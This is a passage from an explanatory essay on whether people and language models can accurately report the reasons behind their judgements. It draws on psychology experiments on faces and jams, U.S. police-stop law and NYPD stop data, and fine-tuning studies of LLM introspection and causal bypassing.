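The choosers' advantage over the observers may not have come from introspection, however. Someone who has always hated living near traffic knows this before she starts, and could report it without observing any of her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think such self-knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, though they should have known their own tastes better. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, background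 and so on also did no better than other observers, though they might have if choosers were relying on theories about people like themselves.

These replies are reasonable but indirect. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested checking more directly, by asking people for their weights *before* they make any choices and seeing whether their later reports are more accurate. Morris and colleagues did not do this, but computer scientists have since run a similar comparison on language models, whose weights they can set.

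For some purposes, the source of the accuracy does not matter. An estate agent who wants to know what a client cares about can use a true answer whether the client reached it by introspection or has long known her own tastes. The source matters more to someone checking whether the client departed from her usual preferences on a particular occasion.

### Influences that are not on the list

The studies of homes and stockings had such different results partly because the researchers asked about different things. The people choosing homes were given nine named attributes, time to compare them, and instructions to notice how they did it, and afterwards they rated the same nine attributes. The shoppers would have had to think of position themselves, and it would have seemed an absurd reason for judging one pair of stockings better than another.

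Morris and colleagues did not ask participants about the options' position on the screen or include it in their model. They also excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. This was a sensible way to remove inattentive participants, but it would also have removed anyone whom position affected very strongly. A participant with a milder tendency to choose the home on the right could have reported all nine weights correctly without being aware of that tendency. The results are therefore compatible with the stockings experiment, and a person can give accurate reasons for a choice but omit something that affected it.

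Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two kinds of research. Other psychologists have found that subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes. If people could report such a change in themselves, general theories about choice would be a poor explanation of their reports, because few people would predict the change.

Until someone runs that experiment, the findings support people's explanations of deliberate judgements more than their explanations of intuitive ones. A nurse who has compared a patient's pulse, breathing and temperature can probably say fairly accurately which worried her most. The findings give much less reason to trust her explanation of a bad feeling about the look in the patient's eyes. Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has set out for them in a table, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people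 to overlook gestures, gaze and tone of voice because there are few words for them. Anyone explaining a judgement about a face must first list its attributes, and doing that can change the judgement.

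## Faces and jams: when describing a judgement changes it

Witnesses to a crime often describe the culprit to the police before they see any photographs of suspects. Such a description leaves a lot out, like the sister's account of her brother at the station. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, found that, surprisingly, it also made witnesses worse at recognising the man.

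### Describing a bank robber

Their participants watched a short film of a bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half of them then described the robber in writing, while the others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick him out from photographs of eight men, with the option of saying he was not there. Of those who had described him, 38.6 per cent picked the right man, compared with 63.6 per cent of the others. In another of their experiments, the descriptions came straight after the film, and the photographs followed a ten-minute task. The figures were then 48.6 and 71.1 per cent.

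These were small experiments, with about 40 people in each group. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated them on a much larger scale, with 31 laboratories that registered their plans before collecting any data. They had meant to repeat only the experiment in which people waited before describing the robber, but the instructions they sent out put the tasks in the wrong order. One laboratory noticed, and 22 of them then ran the experiment again in the intended order. The mistake produced a good test of whether timing matters. Adding up the counts from all the laboratories gives these results:

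| | Picked the robber | Picked someone else | Said he was not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described him at once | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| Listed countries at once | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Described him after 20 minutes | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| Listed countries after 20 minutes | 54% | 25% | 21% |

Describing the robber immediately lowered correct identifications by only about 4 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 7). Describing him after 20 minutes lowered them by 16 points (12 to 20), with a drop in all 22 laboratories. The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on when people give the description.

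Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, tested waits in between, in online experiments with 7,675 American adults. Describing the robber 5 or 10 minutes after the film made almost no difference. Describing him after 14 to 20 minutes lowered correct identifications by 6 to 8 points, from a starting level of 30 to 35 per cent, and one minute of describing lowered them as much as five. Protzko and colleagues conclude that memory suddenly becomes vulnerable between 12 and 14 minutes. Their data can't establish this, because they fitted their curve to seven averages, each uncertain by about 6 points either way, and a gradual increase in vulnerability would look much the same.

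The laboratories' results don show which delay matters, because people who waited longer before describing the robber also had less time between the description and the photographs. Alogna and colleagues point out that police need to know which it was. Witnesses rarely describe a culprit within moments of the crime or see a lineup within moments of describing him. Protzko and colleagues found a similar drop whether the photographs came straight after the description or five minutes later, which suggests that the delay before the description is the one that matters. But five minutes is a poor guide to the days or weeks in a real case, and some earlier experiments found that a longer gap after the description weakened the effect.

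### Worse memory or more caution

Describing a robber could make witnesses less likely to identify him by weakening their memory of him or by making them less willing to pick anyone. The table suggests that both happen. Witnesses who described him immediately picked him less often than those who gave no description, but they also picked wrong men less often and more often said he was not there. Greater caution alone could explain these results. Witnesses who described him after a 20-minute wait picked him much less often than those who gave no description, but picked wrong men just as often. Greater caution should have reduced wrong choices too, so their memory of him had probably also worsened.

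Other evidence is mixed. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, review an experiment by Clare and Lewandowsky in which describing a face had no effect when people had to choose someone from a lineup. When the culprit was missing from the lineup, people who had described him did better than those who hadn't, because they more often declined to choose. But other researchers have found that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it even when they have to choose.

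The distinction affects how much weight an identification deserves. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*, note that both the original study and its replications used only lineups that contained the robber. Such lineups can't show how often witnesses pick an innocent suspect, which the likelihood ratio also requires. Suppose that witnesses who have not described the culprit pick an innocent suspect 6 per cent of the time, and that describing him makes witnesses more cautious and halves that rate. With the identification rates from the 20-minute experiment, the likelihood ratio is 54 ÷ 6 = 9 without a description and 38 ÷ 3 ≈ 13 with one. A court should then give an identification more weight if the witness had described the culprit beforehand, even though doing so made her less likely to identify him. If describing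 him did not change how often witnesses picked an innocent suspect, the ratio with a description would be only about 6.

### Why words might get in the way

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler proposed that people confuse what they have said about a face with what they saw. If so, describing something should do the most harm to people who perceive more than they can put into words, and there is some evidence of this. Chin and Schooler describe an experiment in which people tasted a wine, described it or did something else, and then tried to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in people who drank wine but had no training in it. Trained tasters had words for what they noticed, and people who did not drink wine had noticed little that a description could distort.

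Wine drinkers may differ from other people in many ways, so the same researchers trained volunteers to recognise mushrooms. Some practised telling them apart by eye, and others learned concepts for classifying them. Describing a mushroom made the volunteers who had practised by eye worse at recognising it, and those who had learned concepts better.

But this explanation cannot account for all the findings. In one experiment, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face they had seen, even though they had not described the face and so had no description to mistake for a memory of it. Many studies have also found that people who described a face well were no better at recognising it than people who described it badly.

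Perhaps describing something changes how people look at whatever comes next. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but most words for faces describe parts, such as a nose or a chin. Someone who has just listed features may keep examining the photographs feature by feature. Macrae and Lewis tested this idea with the same robbery film, but had some participants look at large letters made up of small ones instead of describing the robber. Those who named the small letters were worse at picking out the robber than people who read an unrelated text, and those who named the large letters were better. This makes it plausible that attention to detail can impair recognition, though Chin and Schooler acknowledged that hardly anyone had checked directly whether describing a face causes such a shift. They expected different explanations to hold in different situations, which seems the most reasonable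 view of the evidence.

A more recent experiment suggests that the effect may depend on having a mental picture. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found the usual harm in 70 ordinary participants but none in 61 people who cannot form mental images. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Five jams and a list of reasons

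Describing a face can harm a witness's memory of it. Explaining a judgement can also change it, even when the thing being judged is in front of the person. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated. Before rating the jams themselves, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

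*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, by Newell and Shanks in The MIT Press Reader, reports that students' jam ratings correlated .55 with experts' ratings when the students had not analysed their reasons, and .11 when they had. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to whatever is easy to name, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with how much they liked the jam at first.

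Newell and Shanks object that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, and so may have been relying on confused memories of the taste. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five students are too few to settle the matter, but if the objection is right, people could avoid much of the harm by explaining each judgement while its object is still in front of them.

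Students also have no obvious reason to like the jams that experts like. A student who decides on reflection that she prefers a lumpy jam has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude is not harmful in itself, and that someone might even call the new attitude better informed. But they found that people who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choices, and dissatisfaction is a better measure of harm than disagreement with experts.

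A correlation across five jams is a rough measure, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the general result has more support. In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students to choose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with the experts, and Halberstadt and Levine reported a similar effect in 1999. Another group of Wilson and Schooler's students, who had to rate every attribute of every course, also agreed less with the experts, apparently because the exercise made the courses seem more alike. Making nurses score a long list of signs before they say how worried they are might blur their judgement in the same way.

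### When explaining does no harm

These experiments do not show that people should generally avoid explaining their judgements. Chin and Schooler report that thinking aloud made people worse at problems that depend on sudden insight, but not at problems they could solve by working through steps. In some experiments, describing faces even improved recognition. The risk seems greatest when a person judges by overall impression, has few words for what she notices and has to describe it before giving her judgement. A new wine drinker meets all these conditions, a nurse who dislikes the look in a patient's eyes might too, and someone comparing rents and floor areas meets none of them.

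Training can therefore change how risky it is to ask for an explanation. A novice who has read Biederman and Shiffrar's page of instructions has a word for the shape that matters, so describing a chick should at least direct his attention to the right place. An expert who relies on hundreds of remembered types might do worse if asked to describe each chick before sorting it. The experiments with wine and mushrooms suggest that the risk depends on whether the judge's vocabulary matches what he perceives.

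Written reasoning can also lower a language model's accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues gave models six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that deliberation harms people's performance. Models did clearly worse on three of them when they wrote out their reasoning before answering: matching faces, learning to sort objects by a rule with exceptions, and deciding whether strings of letters followed a pattern the model had seen only in examples. The largest gap was on the letter strings, where OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before every answer, scored 36 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. Other differences between the two models may explain some of that gap. The effects on the other three tasks were mixed, probably in part because models do not share all the limits that make deliberation harmful to people's performance.

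Those models are now two years old and much weaker than current ones, so the size of the losses is mainly of historical interest. But comparing a current model's answers with and without written reasoning, as psychologists did with the jam tasters, can still show whether the reasoning makes it worse at a task.

### Reasons for an altered judgement

The students' reasons for liking the jams closely matched the ratings they later gave. Newell and Shanks take this to show that people knew the immediate basis of their ratings, though they allow that some students may have tried to look consistent. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report that students gave their ratings anonymously to a second experimenter who did not know which questions they had answered, which makes that explanation less likely.

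If the students hadn't been asked for reasons, many of them would probably have given different ratings, and on average those would have been closer to the experts'. An auditor could not have detected this by checking whether the reasons matched the ratings, because the request had changed both. The reasons may even have been faithful, since they may well have driven the ratings.

An auditor can partly avoid the problem by recording the judgement before asking for reasons. A nurse could enter her worry score before explaining it, so that a weak explanation would not erase a well-founded worry. However, this makes it easier for her to confabulate, as people did when they explained why they had chosen photographs they had not in fact chosen. A hospital could measure how much asking for reasons first reduces the scores' accuracy by randomly assigning nurses to explain their worry either before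 or after scoring it. It could then compare how well each group's scores predicted what happened to the patients.

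## Police stops: the legal demand that suspicion be put into words

A hospital can let a nurse call an emergency team because she is worried, and ask for her reasons later or not at all. But an American police officer who stops someone in the street needs reasons that a judge could examine afterwards, however good the officer's instincts are.

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with 39 years in the police, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say what had drawn his eye to them, only that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He watched for 10 to 12 minutes as they took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in and coming back to confer, about a dozen trips in all. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he followed them and asked them and a third man for their names. When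 he got a mumbled answer, he patted down their clothes and found revolvers on two of the three.

One of the two, John Terry, argued that the search violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. McFadden had lacked probable cause, the level of evidence that an arrest requires. The Court decided that a brief stop and a pat-down for weapons require less, a standard now known as reasonable suspicion. But the opinion, as quoted by FindLaw, still requires an officer to "point to specific and articulable facts", and courts must give no weight to a mere "hunch". In 1989 the Court again placed the standard between a hunch and probable cause, without giving a number.

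Lerner (2006) complains in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches* that the Court disparaged hunches without noticing that the case had begun with one. That is true, but McFadden needed no legal justification for watching two men in a public street. His hunch led him to watch them, and by the time he seized anyone he had seen things he could describe to a judge.

### Inferences that need training

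The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Cortez* (1981) seems to allow more reliance on intuition. Border Patrol officers in Arizona kept finding the tracks of groups who had walked about 30 miles from Mexico to an isolated stretch of road. One set of prints in each group had the same V-shaped pattern, so the officers concluded that a single guide was leading them. The tracks ran into obstacles that people would have avoided in daylight, which suggested that the groups walked at night. The dates of the tracks suggested that the guide preferred clear nights near weekends. The officers used the usual walking speed to estimate that he would reach the road between 2 and 6 a.m.

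On a likely night they parked 27 miles east of the pick-up point. They watched for any vehicle large enough to carry a group to pass them heading west and return about an hour and a half later. A pickup truck with a camper shell did so, and they stopped it. The guide was in the passenger seat, wearing the shoes.

The Court upheld the stop. It held that trained officers may draw inferences "that might well elude an untrained person", and that courts should weigh the evidence as people in law enforcement would understand it. Officers must still have an objective basis for suspecting the particular person they stop.

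This concedes less to tacit evidence than it seems to, because the officers could state every step of their reasoning. Someone who has never tracked anyone can follow it, just as a novice could follow the page of instructions on chick sexing. *Cortez* lets a judge rely on an officer's knowledge of how smugglers work once the officer has explained it. An officer who could reliably pick out smugglers' trucks but couldn't say how would be asking the judge to accept a conclusion without reasons.

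### Why courts want reasons

A judge cannot assess the grounds for a stop if the officer says only that the man looked wrong. Lerner describes a Washington state case in which an officer explained why he had detained a man by saying, "Call it instinct, intuition, hunch, sixth sense, or whatever". The state's supreme court ruled the stop unconstitutional because accepting such a reason could leave people at the mercy of any officer's discretion.

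Stating a reason can also reveal that it is a bad one. Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, cite research from the 1960s in which an officer said he had questioned a youth because he was "a Negro wearing dark glasses at midnight". If the officer had said only that the youth looked suspicious, nobody could have objected to the role of race, and the officer might not have recognised it himself.

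The rule also requires officers to have these facts before the stop, so finding a gun cannot justify it afterwards. This matters most to people who were carrying nothing illegal, but they seldom get a hearing about whether the police had good reason to stop them, because there is no evidence for a court to exclude and usually no prosecution.

### Lerner's defence of hunches

Lerner replies that the rule rests on a misunderstanding of expertise. Citing Polanyi, he argues that the more skilled people become, the harder they find it to state what they know, and that this should be as true of police officers as of chess players. He also points out that judges trust their own impressions of whether a witness is lying.

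Lerner's more damaging objection is that the rule changes what officers say more than what they do. An officer with a strong hunch acts on it, and months later assembles reasons for a hearing. In one of Lerner's cases, a Houston officer who had frisked a man outside a bar at closing time mentioned that the man was holding his beer in his left hand. The man was armed, and Lerner thinks the officer had a hunch that he was and found the reasons later. The appeal judges split almost evenly over whether the frisk was lawful. A Vermont officer who had pulled over an unfamiliar car on a deserted road at 3 a.m. was more candid, agreeing under questioning that this was "just a hunch". The court ruled against the state, although the people in the car were thieves.

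If two officers are equally accurate, the rule favours the one who is better with words. It may also tempt officers to invent reasons, which would be a problem even if their hunches were worthless.

Lerner has much less evidence that the hunches are good. Nearly all the officers in his cases found something, but these are the cases that reach court. He admits that McFadden's eye may often have been drawn to people who were innocently shopping. Van den Bruel and colleagues could not have shown that doctors' gut feelings were informative without also recording the false alarms.

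Lerner proposes judging officers by their results. He imagines one officer who stops 100 people, 90 of whom turn out to be drug dealers, and another who stops ten people for reasons any court would accept and finds two dealers. He asks why the law should prefer the second officer. *Reasonable Suspicion and the Exclusionary Rule*, a reply published on the law blog *The Volokh Conspiracy*, describes the proposal as replacing a test of what officers knew before a stop with a test of how the stop turned out, and argues that Lerner overlooks why courts insist on the first test.

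Statisticians can partly avoid this objection by using the results of many stops to estimate how likely each one was to succeed, given only what the officer could have known before making it.

### Estimating the chance of a weapon

New York's police made this possible by filling in a form after each stop. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied 760,502 stops between 2008 and 2012 in which officers said they suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. They chose these stops because the form recorded whether the officer found a weapon, which depends less on the officer's discretion than an arrest does.

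They built a statistical model from 301,513 stops made in 2009 and 2010. It used the person's age, sex, race and build, the time and place, how long the officer had watched, and the reasons the officer had ticked, such as "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". It also used the share of weapon stops nearby that had succeeded in the previous year, giving each a weight of

e^(−d²/2)

where d is its distance in kilometres. A stop one kilometre away therefore counted 61 per cent as much as one on the same spot, and a stop three kilometres away about 1 per cent as much. The model added up a weight for each feature and each pair of features, then turned the total into a probability with the same kind of formula that Morris and colleagues used for choices between homes.

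The researchers then applied the model to 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012 that they had not used to build it. Given one stop that had produced a weapon and one that had not, the model rated the first higher 83 per cent of the time. Across groups of stops, officers had also found weapons at about the rates the model predicted.

Officers found a weapon in 3 per cent of these stops. In 43 per cent of the stops, the chance of finding one had been below 1 per cent, and in 19 per cent it had been below half a per cent. The weapons were mostly knives. In a separate analysis of guns alone, the chance of finding a gun was below 1 per cent in 95 per cent of the stops.

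The officers' suspicions may still have had some value. If one passer-by in 1,000 carries an illegal weapon and an officer finds one on every hundredth person he stops, his suspicion has a likelihood ratio of about 10. Goel and colleagues note that a 1 per cent success rate may be at least ten times the rate in the general population. But a small risk is a poor reason to detain and search a stranger, even though it can justify examining a sick child more closely. The courts had set no minimum, although Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in a 2014 case that Fagan and Geller cite, suggested at least 5 per cent and perhaps 10.

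Officers may also have noticed things that the form had no box for, including things they could not have described. Goel and colleagues accept that leaving out such information could have made them overestimate the number of weak stops. But the low success rate among stops that the model rated below 1 per cent is based on what officers found, so it already includes the effect of any tacit evidence they had. Some officers may have done much better than others, but the data could not show this because the published records did not identify officers.

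The police might reply that the stops were meant to deter people from carrying weapons. Goel and colleagues answer that the officers had given suspicion of a weapon as their reason, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal.

The results also differed by race:

| Person stopped | Weapon found | Stops with less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 3.6% | 34% |
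| White | 11% | 19% |

Much of this gap arose because police stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, where most residents were black or Hispanic. But when the model treated the black people as white and kept everything else the same, their predicted rate rose from 2.5 to 3.8 per cent, which suggests that officers also required less evidence to stop a black person. *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program* (Coviello and Persico, 2013) had found no bias against black people, because stops of white people were less productive. The conclusion therefore depends partly on what counts as a productive stop.

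### From reasons to scripts

Fagan and Geller examined the reasons officers gave for about 4.6 million New York stops, for all kinds of suspected crime, between 2004 and 2012. Lawyers for the city and for people suing it had agreed on the tick-boxes on the stop form, choosing reasons that courts had accepted. Fagan and Geller argue that officers came to use these reasons as scripts, stock accounts they learned from one another and could fit to almost any stop.

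The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8. The share of stops that officers attributed to evasive or furtive behaviour grew from about 40 per cent to more than 60. More thorough record-keeping could explain the first change, and perhaps some of the second. But "furtive" can describe almost anything. In one secretly recorded stop, a young man named Alvin Cruz asked why the police had stopped him, and an officer said it was because he kept looking back at them. Cruz said he had been stopped many times and was afraid of the police. If frequent stops make innocent people nervous, nervousness is weaker evidence of guilt.

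Fagan and Geller's best evidence concerns the "high crime area" box, which officers ticked in more than half of all stops. They ticked it about as often in the safest fifth of the city's precincts as in the most dangerous fifth, and comparing smaller areas gave similar results. The box referred to the type of offence under investigation, so an officer in a safe precinct could truthfully have ticked it during a run of burglaries, but this is unlikely to have happened often enough to make the rates equal.

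They also tested whether the recorded reasons helped explain how many stops each precinct made, after allowing for crime, population and the number of officers on patrol. For five of the seven types of stop they analysed, adding the reasons improved the model by no more than 10 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of scripts, because the reasons for individual stops could all be true without explaining why one precinct made more stops than another.

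The officers were not necessarily lying. In about three-quarters of stops they had watched the person for less than two minutes, and they filled in the form afterwards, often under pressure from supervisors to make more stops. Some may have made real observations and ticked the box that came closest. Others may have sincerely given false reasons, like the people who explained why they had chosen photographs they had actually rejected.

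### Checking one stop or many

In *Floyd v. City of New York*, a 2013 case about the constitutionality of the stops, an expert classified the combinations of ticked reasons as adequate or inadequate. "Furtive movements" alone failed, but "furtive movements" together with "high crime area" passed. By this test only 5 per cent of stops lacked reasonable suspicion, which the judge thought was much too low. Goel and colleagues' 43 per cent is not directly comparable, because it covers only weapon stops and uses a 1 per cent threshold that no court had adopted. Even so, many stops that would have passed a check of the forms had almost no chance of finding a weapon.

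A reviewer who reads an officer's reasons for one stop can tell if they would be inadequate even if true. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as crime figures or a recording, to tell whether the reasons were true and whether the officer acted on them. Checking the outcomes of many stops avoids this problem, because the success rate doesn't depend on what officers say about their reasons. Goel, Perelman and Shroff therefore argue that the law should treat stops as programmes rather than isolated events.

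Outcomes are a poor guide to a single stop, however. A citywide rate can't tell a person who was carrying nothing whether the officer had good reason to suspect him. Lerner's proposal that police forces pick out their best officers would also be hard to carry out. Suppose that an ordinary officer finds a weapon in 3 per cent of weapon stops and an exceptional one in 6 per cent. After 100 weapon stops each, about 8 per cent of the ordinary officers would have found six or more weapons by luck. New York's 19,000 or so patrol officers averaged only about 26 stops a year, and most of those were not for weapons.

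The two methods work better together, because outcomes can show which stated reasons deserve weight. Goel and colleagues built a simpler model from the officers' 18 specific reasons and the location, and did not let any reason lower the predicted chance of finding a weapon. Only five reasons raised it. The strongest by far was a suspicious object, which multiplied the odds by about 13, while "furtive movements" added nothing. A judge who saw that box ticked therefore had no reason to think a weapon more likely. Furtive movements may still be informative in the street, because the model compared only people whom officers had already stopped, and officers may have ticked the box when they had little else to go on.

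The researchers turned the result into a scoring rule that officers could use. A stop gets three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights or sounds of a crime, and its total must reach a minimum set for each area. Half of the weapons had come from the 8 per cent of stops that scored highest. When New York cut its weapon stops by 88 per cent in late 2013, the success rate rose from 3 to 11 per cent, so officers can evidently be more selective. But officers who know that a suspicious object is worth three points have a reason to see one, and Goel and colleagues warn that a scoring rule would need regular updating as officers changed their behaviour.

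## Language models asked to report preferences learned from examples

Nobody can measure exactly how much a suspicious bulge influenced a police officer's decision to stop someone, so a court cannot check whether the officer reports that influence accurately. Researchers can make this check on a language model by training it to choose according to a rule they wrote and then asking it what the rule is.

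### A hundred characters with hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100. An option's score was the weighted sum of its attributes, as in the model of people's choices between homes, and the character chose the option with the higher score. Suppose that Macbeth has the weights in this table, which also shows where each flat falls between the lowest value of an attribute (0) and the highest (1):

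| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | −10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nearby shops | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Score** | | **−6** | **64** |

He takes flat B, which is small and has high ceilings. Someone who knew only what most buyers want would have guessed that he preferred more space.

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated at .84 (GPT-4o) and .87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the researchers had meant to teach.

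In fresh conversations, they showed the model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute in deciding between them, but told it not to state its decision. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models were using:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
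| After fine-tuning on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training in reporting | .74 | .75 |

These results rule out two explanations that were hard to exclude in the study of people choosing homes. The models could not have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations. They also could not have relied on general ideas about what people want, because the weights were random and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights.

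To train the models to report preferences, the researchers gave them the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose choices the models had never seen, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is harder to interpret. A model that has to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would buy may use common sense both to choose for him and to report what he cares about, and the training may have taught it to apply common sense more consistently.

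Plunkett and colleagues point out that .75 is close to the .80 that people achieved in one of the studies of homes. But people were reporting their own tastes, many of which others could guess using common sense. The models' reports were less accurate before the extra training, but the models could not use common sense to guess their preferences.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

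The earlier paper *Looking Inward* (2024) compared models' answers about themselves with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Wilson had recommended for people. Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its reply to a given prompt would be. They also trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model, so general ability cannot explain the difference. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o was correct 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama 36.6 per cent.

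The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer prompts more like a Claude model, without giving it new examples of predictions. Where this changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

A model could make such predictions by working out its reply internally and reading off the second letter. This would give it an advantage over an outsider but no information about why it gave the reply. Such a method would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to an auditor. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

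A different model may also be a poor outside comparison simply because it was trained differently. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. When they tested models' judgements about language, the similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model seemed to have in reporting on itself.

Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to asking for reasons. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking or cautious, although no example contained such a description. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found an explanation in a smaller model from Google. The training had mostly added one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, whatever the text was about.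 Adding such a direction without the rest of the training also changed how the model described itself. In a cautious model, the words closest to the direction included "lowering", "cautious" and "clarinet".

A model like this may call itself cautious because training pushed all its answers towards caution, not because it examined its choices. A single fixed push would less easily explain accurate reports of 500 unrelated weights.

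### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

Plunkett and colleagues showed that the models' reports were fairly faithful, but not that the reports were grounded, meaning caused by the process they described. Fine-tuning might have taught a model to choose small flats for Macbeth and, separately, to say that Macbeth dislikes large ones. The report would then be true, but it might stay the same even if later training changed the choices.

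Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave the name causal bypassing to cases where a model correctly reports a change that researchers made inside it, but the change did not cause the report. They compare this to someone who has read that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind. She may correctly say that she is doing this now without having noticed herself doing it. They argue that reports caused by the state they describe are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot give a model facts about how it will behave in every situation.

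Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report how active a single artificial neuron had been while they read a text. The reports were accurate on new texts, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons late in the network. The models must have been estimating the neuron's activity from other information about the text. When the researchers also trained the models on replaced values, the reports matched the neuron's value much more closely.

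Preferences may work differently, because a neuron's activity is not a reason for a choice. But the experiment shows that even very accurate reports can be ungrounded. The way to check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the report changes too, which nobody can do cleanly with a doctor's gut feeling.

### A model that chose well before it could report why

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model whose internal workings they could examine. They trained it only on the characters' choices and tested it at several points during training.

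| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of weights in use with intended weights | .82 | .92 |
| Correlation of reported weights with weights in use | .25 | .83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose well but could not report the basis for its choices, as philosophers imagine is true of chick sexers. After 3,000 steps, it could report the weights accurately, although nobody had trained it to. If the researchers had stopped at 1,000 steps, they might have concluded that such preferences cannot be put into words.

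The result shows that accurate reporting can emerge in this way, but not that it usually does. Atkinson and colleagues had tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the one that did best on choices and reports together. The outcome also depended on model size. Qwen3 models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. Two of the smaller ones ended up giving reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Of the two Google Gemma 4 models they tested, only the larger learned to report its preferences accurately. In successful runs, its reports improved at the same time as its choices.

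### Why it matters where a preference is stored

Qwen3-32B, a language model, processes text in 64 layers, each passing its results to the next. Atkinson and colleagues went through the layers one after another, removing what the model had learned in each, and noted when its choices and reports changed. After 3,000 training steps, the changes came five or six layers earlier than after 1,000, so the information about the characters' preferences had moved towards the start of the network.

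To test whether this mattered, they used a smaller model with 40 layers, which had learned to choose well but not to report. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them, so limiting the training to fewer layers was not enough by itself.

The researchers suggest that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if the preference is stored in an early enough layer. This is plausible because each layer can use only what earlier layers have passed on. But it remains a conjecture and does not explain why the preferences moved during training.

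If it is right, a disposition can be tacit because of where it is stored, even if it can be stated in five numbers. This would be a fourth way for knowledge to be tacit, besides the three meanings that philosophers distinguish. It gives no direct evidence about people, whose brains do not work as a single series of layers.

### A test that does not read the report

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise grounded reports without knowing whether they are true. If a model's reports depend on the same stored information as its choices, the same parts of the network should matter for both.

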